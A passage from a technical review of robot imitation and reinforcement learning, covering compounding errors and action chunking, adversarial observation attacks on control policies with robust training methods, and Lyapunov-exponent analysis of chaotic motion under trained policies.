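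For example, suppose the expert is one of 1,000 deterministic policies, and the learner picks any of these policies that matches every action in 1,000 recorded episodes. A policy that departs from the expert in more than 1% of episodes has at most a 0.004% chance of matching all the recordings. The chance that at least one such policy matches them all is therefore below 5%, regardless of episode length.

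This argument counts how often the learner's action exactly matches the expert's, and continuous actions generally match exactly only after rounding. Many large robot policies already round their actions to a fixed list of values so that they can predict them as a language model predicts words. But the robot executes the rounded action, which differs slightly from the expert's even if the learner predicts the right entry on the list. More demonstrations don't remove this difference. It displaces the robot, and the learner's response to the displacement can amplify it exponentially, as in the two-system example.

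Cao and Xie prove that rounding errors grow at most polynomially with the horizon under two conditions. Small action errors must cause only small drift around the expert's trajectories, and the probabilities of the rounded actions must be almost the same in nearby states. They also show that a Lipschitz limit on the policy is not enough to prevent exponential error growth.

The condition on probabilities suits experts whose actions vary randomly. A deterministic expert can violate it near the boundary between two rounded values. Cao and Xie consider a relaxed version of the condition that ignores small changes in the action.

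### Executing actions in chunks

A policy that executes chunks of actions observes the state only at the start of each chunk, so it can't react wrongly to a displacement at every step. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that long enough chunks prevent exponential error growth if the system is incrementally stable without feedback.

In their analysis, the learner plans a chunk by running its policy in a model of the system for ℓ steps. The closed loop in the model has to be stable, but the model may be inaccurate. Let C and ρ be the stability constants of both the real system and the loop in the model, and let L be the policy's Lipschitz constant. Suppose two runs are a distance d apart when a chunk begins.

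The simulated states i steps into the chunk differ by at most C·ρ^i·d, so the planned actions differ by at most L·C·ρ^i·d. The real system shrinks the effect of each of these differences over the rest of the chunk. Adding them to what remains of the initial distance gives a distance at the end of the chunk of at most

ρ^ℓ·(C + C²·L·ℓ/ρ)·d.

The term in brackets grows linearly with ℓ, while ρ^ℓ shrinks exponentially, so a long enough chunk brings the runs closer together. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the required length is 13 steps for L = 1, 26 for L = 10 and 38 for L = 100. Zhang and colleagues state the condition as

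ℓ > log(p)/log(1/ρ),

where p is a polynomial in L and C. The total squared drift, with each step's contribution limited to 1, is then at most a constant times the total squared training error. The constant does not depend on the horizon.

The guarantee requires the robot to execute the chunks it predicts. If it plans 20 actions but replans after the first, it again reacts to the state at every step. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a stand and hangs a tool on it. The expert was a deterministic trained policy that acted on the full state. With 100 demonstrations, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate, while predicting more actions without executing them had little lasting effect.

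The arm in this task follows position commands, and its low-level controller provides the stability that the theorem requires. The half-cheetah has no such controller, and executing chunks there failed badly.

### Adding noise to the demonstrations

For systems that are unstable without feedback, Zhang and colleagues instead add random noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations, but record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the system off its usual path, so the recordings show how the expert corrects the deviation.

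Action noise suits this because a learner's errors also enter through its actions. The noise moves the state most in the directions where the expert's loop is most sensitive to such errors, so the learner gets the most information about the corrections that matter most. In the two-system example, noise in u would move x away from zero and show which expert the learner is copying.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if only half the demonstrations have noise, the total squared drift is at most of order T/σ² times the squared training error on this mixture, where σ is the size of the noise. The bound assumes that the expert stabilizes the system, that the dynamics and policies are smooth, and that the noise is small enough for the system to behave almost linearly around the expert's path. The clean demonstrations are necessary because noise shifts the average path in a nonlinear system, so a learner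 that sees only noisy demonstrations may have an error on the clean path that more data cannot remove.

On the half-cheetah, where actions range from −1 to 1, adding noise of about 0.4 to each of the expert's actions improved the learner if the recordings contained the intended actions. Recording the noisy actions instead severely hurt the learner's performance. Noise injection with the intended actions recorded performed about as well as DAgger, which repeatedly runs the learner, asks the expert for the right action in each state it reaches, and retrains. Noise injection needs only one round of data collection, without running the learner, but adding noise to a real robot's actions may be impractical during delicate work.

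### Delayed policies

Experiments in 2026 tested whether chunks help real robot policies for the reason the theory gives. The main alternative explanation is that chunks help because human demonstrators do not choose each action from the current state alone. For example, a person opening a drawer may pause at the handle to check the grip. A policy that receives only the current image cannot determine how long the pause has lasted, so it may stop for too long or move too early. A chunk can include the whole pause and the movement after it.

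*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunks with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. If chunks helped only by reducing the number of decisions, delayed policies should not match them. The table gives success rates in percent on simulated manipulation tasks with human demonstrations, using the best chunk length or delay for each.

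| Tasks | Current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Fixed delays did about as well as chunks on Libero, but recovered only about half of the chunks' advantage on Tool Hang. Choosing a random delay at every step closed most of the remaining gap. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that chunks and random delays both combine many different predictions, much as averaging several models does. On three tasks with a real robot arm, random delays matched or beat chunks, with 50 trials per method.

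These results don't rule out compounding errors, because a delay can reduce those too. Lazzati and colleagues consider systems and policies with Lipschitz constants of 1, for which the growth factor K from the basic recursion is 2. Over ten steps, the drift can grow 1,024-fold. Within a chunk, all the actions depend on the state at the start, so each step adds at most the drift at the start, plus new errors. A ten-step chunk then multiplies the drift by at most 11. They prove the same bound, of order (k + 1)^(T/k) times the training error, for chunks of k steps and for delays of k steps. In both cases, the policy acts on an observation that has had less time to drift.

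Human hesitation alone doesn't explain the benefit of action chunks either. Across Libero-90, Lazzati and colleagues predicted the demonstrator's action best from the observation ten steps earlier, which suggests that people often act on older information. But the tasks where the older observation improved prediction most were not generally those where chunks helped most. On several tasks, chunks raised the success rate substantially even though the current observation predicted the demonstrator's actions almost as well as an older one.

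### Replanning and corrective data

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, changed the expert instead. They trained policies that saw two frames and predicted 15 actions, then varied the chunk length, which is the number of these actions the robot executed before replanning. The four simulated tasks were attaching a table leg, inserting a gear, pushing a T-shaped block and completing a series of kitchen chores. With human demonstrations, success was highest at intermediate chunk lengths. With experts that based each action only on what the learner could also see, replanning after every action was best on all four tasks.

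On the table-leg task, Zeng and colleagues then gave their scripted expert hidden habits, such as pausing for up to 16 steps or repeating an alignment movement a hidden number of times. Intermediate chunk lengths again performed best. When the learner replanned after every action, it often kept aligning the leg without ever inserting it.

They also tried to reduce compounding errors directly. With 100 demonstrations from the memoryless expert, chunks of four actions were still best, and the best length shifted only slightly from 200 to 1,000 demonstrations. If compounding errors were the main problem, more demonstrations or corrective data should have helped most when the robot replanned at every step.

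In the corrective data, the expert took over at a moment chosen before each failure. Three rounds of 40 corrections each slightly favoured shorter chunks for the memoryless expert and made no noticeable difference for the expert with hidden habits. The corrections fixed missed insertions but not the endless alignment, because they contained the same hidden counts.

A longer memory helped. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with hidden habits, policies given 12 to 20 frames and executing fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success. The best two-frame policy reached 90.6% by executing six actions at a time.

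In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) built scripted experts that imitate people's smooth, varied movements and can generate practically unlimited demonstrations. Policies that chose one action at a time still failed almost completely on two tasks, while policies that chose chunks of 25 actions worked. On one task, random delays of up to nine steps recovered much of the benefit of chunking, but not all of it.

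Park and Levine then removed the expert's memory by making it draw a new plan at every step. This narrowed the gap between chunks and single actions but did not close it. Giving the learner a history of past states lowered its training error but could also reduce its success rate, contrary to what Zeng and colleagues found with longer memories.

### Which assumptions may fail

Zeng and colleagues' experiments don't contradict the exponential lower bound, which shows only that error grows exponentially in some problems. Their policies use state-dependent noise, so they are not simple as the lower-bound theorem defines it, and their demonstrations may be varied enough to show how the expert corrects errors. The chunking theorem gives a sufficient condition for stability, and a policy that replans at every step may also meet it.

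Zeng and colleagues' findings do conflict with the Tool Hang experiment, where chunks helped even though the expert was memoryless. They suggest that the experiment's 100 demonstrations were too few, which fits their own result with 100 demonstrations. They also suggest that the expert failed in about 30% of episodes, and that discarding these made it appear to have a memory. This second explanation is less convincing for a deterministic expert that acts on the full state, because discarding episodes changes which states appear in the recordings but not which action the expert takes in each state.

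The theory assumes a memoryless expert, which people clearly are not. It also assumes that the system is stable without feedback, which is false for some of the robots on which chunks help. Park and Levine's simulated arms and the real arm of Lazzati and colleagues receive relative commands, such as "turn this joint by one degree". If two arms in different positions carry out the same relative commands, they stay the same distance apart instead of getting closer. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues doesn't cover this case, but the weaker bound of Lazzati and colleagues can, because it only requires that the system itself does not push trajectories apart.

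The control rate may explain why random delays did not fully replace chunks in Park and Levine's experiments. Their standard tasks run at 50 steps per second, while Lazzati and colleagues worked at 15 to 20. When Lazzati and colleagues tried 50 to 60 steps per second, delayed policies no longer matched chunks. Treating every five actions as one unit greatly improved the delayed policies, possibly because people adjust their movements only a few times per second.

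## One-step attacks, planned attacks and smoother policies

The damage from a false observation depends on more than how much it changes the policy's action. When attacks on a trained policy share the same limit on how far each observation may be off, those that take later consequences into account usually reduce the policy's reward more than those that only maximize the change in the action. Training a policy to change its actions less still helps against most attacks, but it can also weaken the corrections that keep drift small.

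### How an attacker chooses a false observation

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the state-adversarial model, also designed the maximal action difference attack. At each step, it looks for the allowed observation ŝ that maximizes

(π(ŝ) − π(s))ᵀ·Σ⁻¹·(π(ŝ) − π(s)),

where π gives the policy's average action and Σ is the covariance matrix of its action noise. The attack uses no information about rewards or dynamics.

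It also doesn't account for the direction of the change. If the policy is a = −0.1·s, a reading that is 0.1 too high changes the action by as much as one that is 0.1 too low, so the attack could use either. But direction matters in the borderline system from the first section, because errors with the same sign add up there and alternating errors cancel out.

A value-guided attack uses Q(s, a), the expected total reward after taking action a in state s. It searches for the observation ŝ that minimizes Q(s, π(ŝ)), the one that makes the policy π take the worst action for the true state. The attack is only as good as its estimate of Q, and some training algorithms don't produce one. Zhang and colleagues' version, Robust Sarsa, therefore runs the trained policy and learns a new estimate from the resulting data. It penalizes sudden jumps in Q between similar actions, because these could mislead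 the search.

Q gives the expected return if the policy continues undisturbed after the wrong action, but an adversary that will attack again can take its later attacks into account. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained such an adversary by reinforcement learning, using the negative of the policy's reward as the adversary's reward. An exact solution to the adversary's problem would give the policy's worst-case reward, but a trained neural network only approximates it.

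### The same budget on the same robots

The 2021 study compared these attacks on four simulated robots. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes for policies trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and with SA-PPO, which adds a penalty on action changes.

| Robot and budget | Training | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Value-guided | Learned adversary |
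|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | PPO | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,710 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker, 0.05 | PPO | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| Ant, 0.15 | PPO | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| Half-cheetah, 0.15 | PPO | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
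| | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

For the PPO policies, the reward falls from left to right on every robot. On Ant and the half-cheetah, the value-guided attack nearly stops the robot, while the learned adversary makes it move backwards.

If the maximal action difference attack finds the largest possible action change in each state, the value-guided attack cannot change the action more, yet it usually does more damage. The study doesn't report the action deviations, so the relative size of the changes is an inference. The comparison also favours the value-guided and learned attacks, because Zhang and colleagues tried several settings for each and reported the lowest reward, though this is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. In the 2020 tests, one walker's reward was 4,620 without an attack, 4,469 under the maximal action difference attack and 914 under the value-guided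 one.

### Similar action changes, different damage

*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured both the action changes and the lost reward when DreamerV3 agents were attacked. These agents act on camera images and carry a memory from step to step. Every attack could change each pixel by up to 24/255 of the brightness range. The paper's own attack, also called CIVA, lowers the agent's estimate of its future reward. It combines 32 image patterns extracted from earlier attacks on the same agent and smooths the result from frame to frame.

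The table shows some of their results on a simulated walker, with the action change measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

| Attack | Action change | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal action difference | 0.753 | 1.8% |
| DAPGD, aimed at the action distribution | 0.775 | 18.8% |
| CIVA without smoothing | 0.798 | 26.8% |
| CIVA aimed at the predicted immediate reward | 1.054 | 4.8% |
| CIVA | 1.130 | 26.1% |
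| PA-AD, a learned adversary | 1.35 | 17.4% |

The versions of CIVA give the cleanest comparison. Aiming the attack at the immediate reward instead of the long-term value left the action change almost the same but cut the damage to less than a fifth of what it had been. Removing the smoothing lowered the action change by almost a third and slightly increased the damage.

Across the six attacks in the main comparison, the size of the action change tracked lost reward more closely on Pong (rank correlation 0.83) than on the walker (0.37). These figures come from only five episodes per attack and one trained agent per task. The search in the maximal action difference attack also probably worked poorly on the walker agent, because the attack is meant to cause the largest action change but caused the smallest of the six.

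### Attacks at chosen moments

An attacker who can interfere at only a few steps should pick those where a wrong action does lasting damage, such as the moment before the ball reaches the paddle in Pong. Luu and colleagues describe early attacks of this kind from 2017. One used the value function to decide when to attack, and another planned a series of false observations to lead the agent to a chosen state.

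*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares attacks in the video game Breakout. Three methods that attack only selected frames did less damage than a basic attack on every frame. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of locating the critical states.

A well-timed attack can nevertheless make a controller fail sooner than a constant one. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) studies adversaries that block a controller's signals instead of falsifying its observations. In one example, the controller had to keep an angle within 12 degrees. Blocking its signals continuously made it fail after 0.64 seconds. A learned adversary that waited before blocking made it fail after 0.56 seconds, while blocking only 57% of the time. Against a conventional controller that acts at regular intervals, however, the adversary learned to block continuously in two of three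 systems.

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) varied the timing of attacks on four Dreamer-type agents across 20 tasks. The attacks covered every frame, only the first or second half of an episode, or one frame at regular intervals. Early and frequent attacks were especially harmful. An early attack leaves more time for a displaced state to reduce reward, but these agents can also retain the effect of a false image in memory after the attack stops. The lost reward therefore doesn't show how much of the damage came from drift in the robot's own state.

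### Penalizing changes in the action

Zhang and colleagues derived the penalty in SA-PPO from Theorem 5, their bound on value loss. For each state the policy visits in training, the algorithm maximizes the expression in the maximal action difference attack over the allowed observations. It multiplies half the sum of these maximum values by a weight κ and adds the result to the usual training loss. Finding the exact maximum is hard, so the algorithm either estimates it with a noisy gradient search or computes an upper bound with a network verifier.

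SA-PPO's penalty and the maximal action difference attack use the same quantity, so we expect SA-PPO to do well under that attack. Other attacks are a more independent test. Under the learned adversary, SA-PPO also earned more reward than PPO on all four robots in the table.

Without an attack, the penalty roughly halved the reward on the half-cheetah but did not reduce it on the hopper or walker. In the 2020 tests on a simulated humanoid, it raised the reward from 5,271 to 6,624 without an attack and from 884 to 6,074 under the strongest attack. Too large a penalty is harmful. With the largest weight tested in 2021, the hopper earned only 1,436 without an attack.

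Early attempts to train directly on attacked episodes worked badly. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a hopper in half of its training steps, it later earned a reward of only 174 even without attacks. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the underlying problem, which is that attacks that are too strong prevent the agent from learning the task, while attacks that are too weak don't make it robust.

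The 2021 study introduced ATLA, which alternates between training the policy and training a learned adversary. The best version also used the action penalty and gave the policy a memory. On the half-cheetah, it scored 6,157 without an attack and 4,806 under the strongest attack, both well above SA-PPO's results.

Memory can help because a false observation may conflict with earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues showed this in a small grid world, where the agent had to reach a goal and avoid traps. The adversary could make the agent walk into a trap repeatedly by showing it a neighbouring cell instead of its true one. The agent's policy was an exact table, so a neural network could not have caused these failures. A policy that kept track of past observations earned almost the full reward under the same attack.

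### Stronger tests in 2026

The reward measured under an attack is an upper bound on the worst-case reward, because another attack might lower it further, whereas a certified reward is a lower bound. To get closer to the worst case, Andam and colleagues tested each combination of training method and robot against 2,328 attackers, which took about 1,382 hours of processor time per combination. The attackers were value-guided attacks and two types of learned adversary, each with many settings.

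The table gives the reward without an attack, then the lowest reward under any of the three attack types. These are averages over the middle half of the episodes, so a few extreme episodes have little effect.

| Training method | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA (action penalty) | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
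| WocaR with action penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |

Under attack, the reward of the 2026 walker with the plain action penalty fell to 401, compared with 2,908 in 2021. The 2021 policy would not necessarily have failed too. The 2026 policy earned far more without an attack, and its higher speed may have made it less robust.

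WocaR trains the policy to prefer actions whose value stays high even if an adversary attacks later. On its own, it failed badly on the walker, but with the action penalty it kept 93% of its reward. Limiting action changes can therefore preserve much more of the reward, even though the size of those changes alone doesn't determine the damage.

During training, the two RaC methods raise the penalty weight when the estimated value loss exceeds a tolerated fraction of the reward and lower it otherwise. RaC-SA estimates this loss from the size of the action changes, while RaC-Radial also estimates how much the changed actions would reduce the reward. RaC-Radial had the highest worst-case reward on the hopper and walker, and RaC-SA on the half-cheetah.

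The tolerance is a training target, not a guarantee. The RaC-SA walker in the table had a tolerance of 10% but lost 33% of its reward. The method leaves out some terms of the bound and estimates its constants from the states it visits. A stricter tolerance could also lower the reward. Under the value-guided attack, the RaC-Radial half-cheetah earned 4,680 with a tolerance of 20% but 888 with 10%.

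Andam and colleagues chose the policies for the table partly by their rewards under these same attacks, so the results are somewhat optimistic. Even so, their best hopper policy earned less than the 1,772 reward that the best version of ATLA reached in 2021. The ATLA policy had a memory and faced hundreds of attackers instead of thousands.

### Lipschitz limits built into the network

A penalty acts only on the states that the policy visits in training. A network can instead be built to keep its Lipschitz constant below a chosen limit everywhere. The simplest method, spectral normalization, rescales each layer so that it cannot stretch distances. However, the product of the layers' limits usually overestimates how much the whole network can stretch distances, so the policy ends up much smoother than the limit requires.

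*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compares this method with newer designs, including the Sandwich layer, which can represent more functions under the same limit. The table shows results on Pong, where 21 is a perfect score. The last column gives the average Euclidean size of the smallest image change that made the policy lose.

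| Network | Lipschitz limit | Largest measured stretch | Score without attack | Smallest winning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalization | 10 | 2.8 | −19.4 | – |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.2 | 17.5 | 183 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.9 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

With a limit of 10, the Sandwich network tolerated attacks at least ten times larger than the ordinary network did, and its score without attacks was almost as high. A spectrally normalized network with the same limit never learned to win. But the attacks were designed to maximize the immediate change in the network's output rather than to lower the score, so a planned attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation.

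Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, built SortRL, a network for discrete actions. It gives each action a score that changes by at most ε if no pixel changes by more than ε. By the same reasoning as CROP's certificate, the chosen action cannot change if the gap between the two best scores is more than 2ε. SortRL learns by copying an ordinary trained policy while widening these gaps.

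On the video game Road Runner, SortRL scored 43,697 without an attack and 40,905 with pixel errors of up to 5/255. A policy trained with the action penalty for discrete actions fell from 45,870 to 3,350. These attacks also tried only to change the immediate action. But for errors of up to 1/255, Nie and colleagues proved that 99.98% of SortRL's actions would stay the same, whatever the attack.

### When smoothness weakens feedback

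SortRL's scores change gradually, but its action can still switch abruptly when one score overtakes another. Some tasks require such abrupt changes, which a continuous policy with a Lipschitz limit cannot make. For example, the best policy for swinging up a pendulum with a weak motor abruptly reverses the torque in certain states.

Barbara and colleagues found that a limit of 4 barely affected performance on this task, with a reward of −157 compared with −153 for an ordinary network. They then attacked both policies with false readings optimized over 50 steps at a time, using the simulator's equations. The ordinary policy could no longer hold the pendulum upright, while under the smoother policy the pendulum only swayed slightly. But with a limit of 3, the policy performed worse even without an attack.

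A simple system shows why a middle value can be best. Its dynamics are s' = 1.2·s + a, its policy is a = −p·s, and its readings may be off by up to 0.1. The policy's Lipschitz constant is p, so the action deviation is at most 0.1·p. Each step multiplies the existing drift by 1.2 − p.

| p | Largest action deviation | Factor on existing drift | Long-run limit on drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.1 | none |
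| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| 1.2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2.0 | 0.20 | −0.8 | 1 |

The smoothest policy has the smallest action deviation, but it is the only one whose drift has no limit, because it is too weak to stop the state from growing. Raising p to 1.2 makes the action deviation twelve times larger but limits the drift to 0.12. Above 1.2, the policy overcorrects and the drift limit rises again.

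The same effect may explain one of Luu and colleagues' results. They scored policies by their average reward over a range of attack strengths, with 100 as the maximum. On a task of balancing a pendulum on a cart, the action penalty raised the score from 60 to 88 under the maximal action difference attack but lowered it from 69 to 62 under a value-guided attack. The evidence is weak, since the score of 69 varied by about 13 points between training runs. The value-guided attack also relied on each agent's own value function, so it may have worked better against some agents than others. On the other four tasks, the penalty helped against both attacks.

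The reward under attack depends on both how far the actions deviate and how well the policy corrects the deviations. To separate the two, researchers could displace a robot, give it correct observations and measure how quickly it returns to its original motion. A training penalty on Lyapunov exponents, which the next section covers, acts directly on this recovery.

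## Chaotic motion under trained policies

A trained policy can earn a high reward even if its closed loop greatly amplifies small displacements. Young and Pugeault found that nearby trajectories of simulated walking and running robots separated exponentially under policies from all three learning algorithms they tested. The separation eventually stops growing because the robot's joints and the floor limit the states it can reach. Mathematicians call motion chaotic when it stays bounded but nearby trajectories separate exponentially.

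### Lyapunov exponents

The largest Lyapunov exponent λ is the long-run average rate at which a tiny displacement d grows:

λ = lim (1/t)·ln(‖d_t‖/‖d₀‖),

where the initial displacement d₀ goes to zero first and then the number of steps t goes to infinity. While the drift is still small, it grows roughly as e^(λt). For the three systems d' = k·d from the first section, λ is ln k, which gives −0.105 for k = 0.9, 0 for k = 1 and 0.095 for k = 1.1. The exponent is an average along an actual trajectory, so it can be far lower than a worst-case growth rate.

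A system with N state variables has N Lyapunov exponents. The dynamics stretch a tiny ball of states in some directions and squeeze it in others, turning it into an ellipsoid. Each exponent is the growth rate of one axis of the ellipsoid, and the sum of the exponents is the growth rate of its volume.

In 1980, Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues published the standard way to estimate all the Lyapunov exponents of a system. For an N-dimensional system, the program runs N copies alongside the original, each displaced slightly in a different direction. After a few steps, it goes through the displacements in order and removes from each the part that lies along the earlier ones (Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization). It then records the logarithm of the factor by which the remainder has grown and resets the remainder to the original size. The average logarithmic growth per step of each displacement estimates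 one exponent.

Suppose the displacement follows d₁' = 1.1·d₁ + 0.3·d₂ and d₂' = 0.5·d₂. A unit displacement in d₁ grows to 1.1, so the first Lyapunov exponent is ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095. A unit displacement in d₂ becomes (0.3, 0.5). Removing the part along d₁ leaves 0.5, so the second exponent is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693. If that part were not removed, the second displacement would gradually turn towards d₁ and grow at the same rate as the first, so both estimates would give the largest exponent.

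If the largest exponent is negative, nearby trajectories converge and the system is stable. Young and Pugeault classify a system as chaotic if the largest exponent is positive but the sum of the exponents is negative, and as unstable if both are positive. These signs alone don't establish chaos. The example above has a positive largest exponent and a negative sum, but if the state follows the same equations, it grows without limit. Wang, Herbert and Gao also point out in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) that a system with an unstable resting point can have a positive exponent without being chaotic. Bounded motion is a reasonable assumption for a robot that keeps walking, but it needs a separate check.

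### Seven control tasks

Young and Pugeault used seven simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The three simple tasks were moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. In three of the others, a two-legged walker had to stand, walk or run, and in the last, a half-cheetah had to run. The simple tasks have four state variables and the others have 18. The dynamics contain no random noise.

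They trained three policies per task with each of Dreamer V3, SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradients). They estimated the exponents from 20 initial states per policy, with displacements of 0.0001 and runs of 1,000 steps. They reset the displacements every ten steps. At an exponent of 0.16, a displacement grows only fivefold in that time. Without resetting, it would reach 1 after about 57 steps, and the limits on the robot's motion would distort the estimate.

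On the simple tasks, the largest Lyapunov exponent was negative for SAC and TD3 but slightly positive for Dreamer V3. On the walker and half-cheetah tasks, it was positive for all three algorithms, while the sum of the exponents was negative. With a controller that took no actions, the largest exponent was zero on every task, so the chaos came from the policies' actions. But an unpowered walker collapses, so this baseline cannot show whether a robot could walk without chaos.

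In one test, a walker controlled by a SAC policy started several runs from positions that differed only in torso angle, by 0.0005 degrees. The runs clearly diverged after about 50 steps and ended with quite different total rewards.

Young and Pugeault also estimated an exponent for the sequence of rewards. It was negative on the simple tasks, even for Dreamer V3, whose states diverged there, and positive on the other four tasks. A positive exponent means that the reward at a given step becomes unpredictable, but the total need not change much. For example, two walkers that are out of step can receive different rewards at each moment and similar totals. However, some sizes of initial displacement greatly lowered the SAC walker's total, although its policy performed well on average.

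### Penalizing divergence during training

To reduce the chaos, Young and Pugeault added a penalty to Dreamer V3's training. Dreamer V3's learned model includes randomness, so repeated predictions from the same state differ. The new algorithm predicts the next 15 steps three times and adds the variance between the predictions to the policy's training loss. The variance covers both the predicted states and the model's internal memory.

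| Task | Reward, original | Reward, with penalty | Largest exponent, original | Largest exponent, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 870 | 881 | 0.033 | −0.028 |
| Pole, balance | 979 | 971 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Pole, swing up | 781 | 866 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Walker, stand | 973 | 962 | 0.169 | 0.065 |
| Walker, walk | 949 | 951 | 0.161 | 0.141 |
| Walker, run | 646 | 698 | 0.135 | 0.111 |
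| Half-cheetah, run | 738 | 675 | 0.034 | 0.028 |

The exponent fell on six tasks but became negative only for the point mass. The improvement is small in practice for the walking robot, where a displacement of 0.0001 takes about 66 steps to grow to 1, compared with 57 before.

They then added Gaussian noise to every observation in every task except the point mass. Under noise, the penalty significantly improved the reward on both pole tasks and on the walker's walking and running tasks. It made little difference on the other two tasks.

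These gains don't match the changes in the exponent. Among the six tasks, the exponent fell most for the standing walker, whose reward under noise hardly changed, and rose for the pole swing-up, whose reward under noise improved. This is possibly because the variance between predictions also depends on the model's uncertainty. A policy can reduce that variance by staying in states that the model predicts well, without correcting displacements any faster.

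### Walking without chaos

*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) attributes much of the chaos to rewards that leave parts of the state unconstrained. For example, the reward for a walking humanoid depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so its limbs can move in many ways without reducing the reward.

GIFT takes a trained policy, runs it from 128 initial states and keeps the recording with the highest reward. It then continues training with a new reward for following that recording. At each step, the algorithm finds the recorded observation closest to the current one and takes the observation after it as the target. If the robot's next observation is a distance x from the target, the reward is

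1/(κ²·x² + 1),

where κ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. The original reward plays no further part. The table shows the results for SAC on five tasks.

| Task | Reward, SAC | Reward, with GIFT | Largest exponent, SAC | Largest exponent, with GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 976 | 974 | 0.066 | 0.005 |
| Walker, run | 759 | 735 | 0.084 | 0.011 |
| Humanoid, stand | 937 | 962 | 0.065 | 0.006 |
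| Humanoid, walk | 920 | 940 | 0.192 | 0.003 |
| Humanoid, run | 282 | 346 | 0.206 | 0.004 |

The exponents fell by factors of 8 to 56, with little change in reward on most tasks. The remaining values are close to zero. An exponent of 0.004 corresponds to about 55-fold growth over a 1,000-step episode, and a stable system can also produce that much growth temporarily.

Young and Pugeault report a roughly tenfold reduction for PPO as well, but their figures don't support this. The PPO exponents fell by a factor of about three at most, and the exponent for the walker's walking task rose from 0.046 to 0.053. The PPO humanoids never learned their tasks, earning fewer than 100 points out of 1,000, so their low exponents are weak evidence about walking. Unconstrained rewards also cannot explain all the chaos, because Dreamer V3 was chaotic even on the pole tasks, where the reward favours a fixed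 position.

Like *GIFT*, *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides evidence that a robot can walk without chaos. In that paper, a humanoid learned to follow a precomputed periodic gait, with rewards based on a Lyapunov function. From a standing position, its state approached the gait exponentially.

An upright posture is unstable without feedback, but this does not make the closed loop chaotic. *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (Shah, Chung and colleagues, 2026) rewards this kind of instability. The reward is the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents, computed as if the robot replayed its actions without reacting to displacements. With this reward alone, agents learned to raise single, double and triple pendulums and hold them almost perfectly upright. Small displacements grow fastest in that position if nothing corrects them, but a policy that reacts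 to them can keep the pendulum up.

*Lyapunov Exponent as Physics-Informed Dense Reward* (Andrejev, 2026) used the largest Lyapunov exponent as the reward signal to stabilize a pendulum whose pivot can move only up and down. The agent learned to keep the pendulum upright by oscillating the pivot, and to damp the remaining swing.

### Fractal return surfaces

A small change to a policy's weights slightly changes its action in almost every state. In a chaotic system, even tiny changes in action can noticeably alter the total reward. Wang and colleagues calculated when this happens by comparing how fast trajectories separate with how fast discounting reduces the weight of later rewards.

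Suppose two runs of the same policy start a distance δ apart. While their drift is small, the difference in reward at step t is at most proportional to δ·e^(λt). With the discount factor γ, its contribution to the total is proportional to

γ^t·δ·e^(λt) = δ·e^((λ + ln γ)·t).

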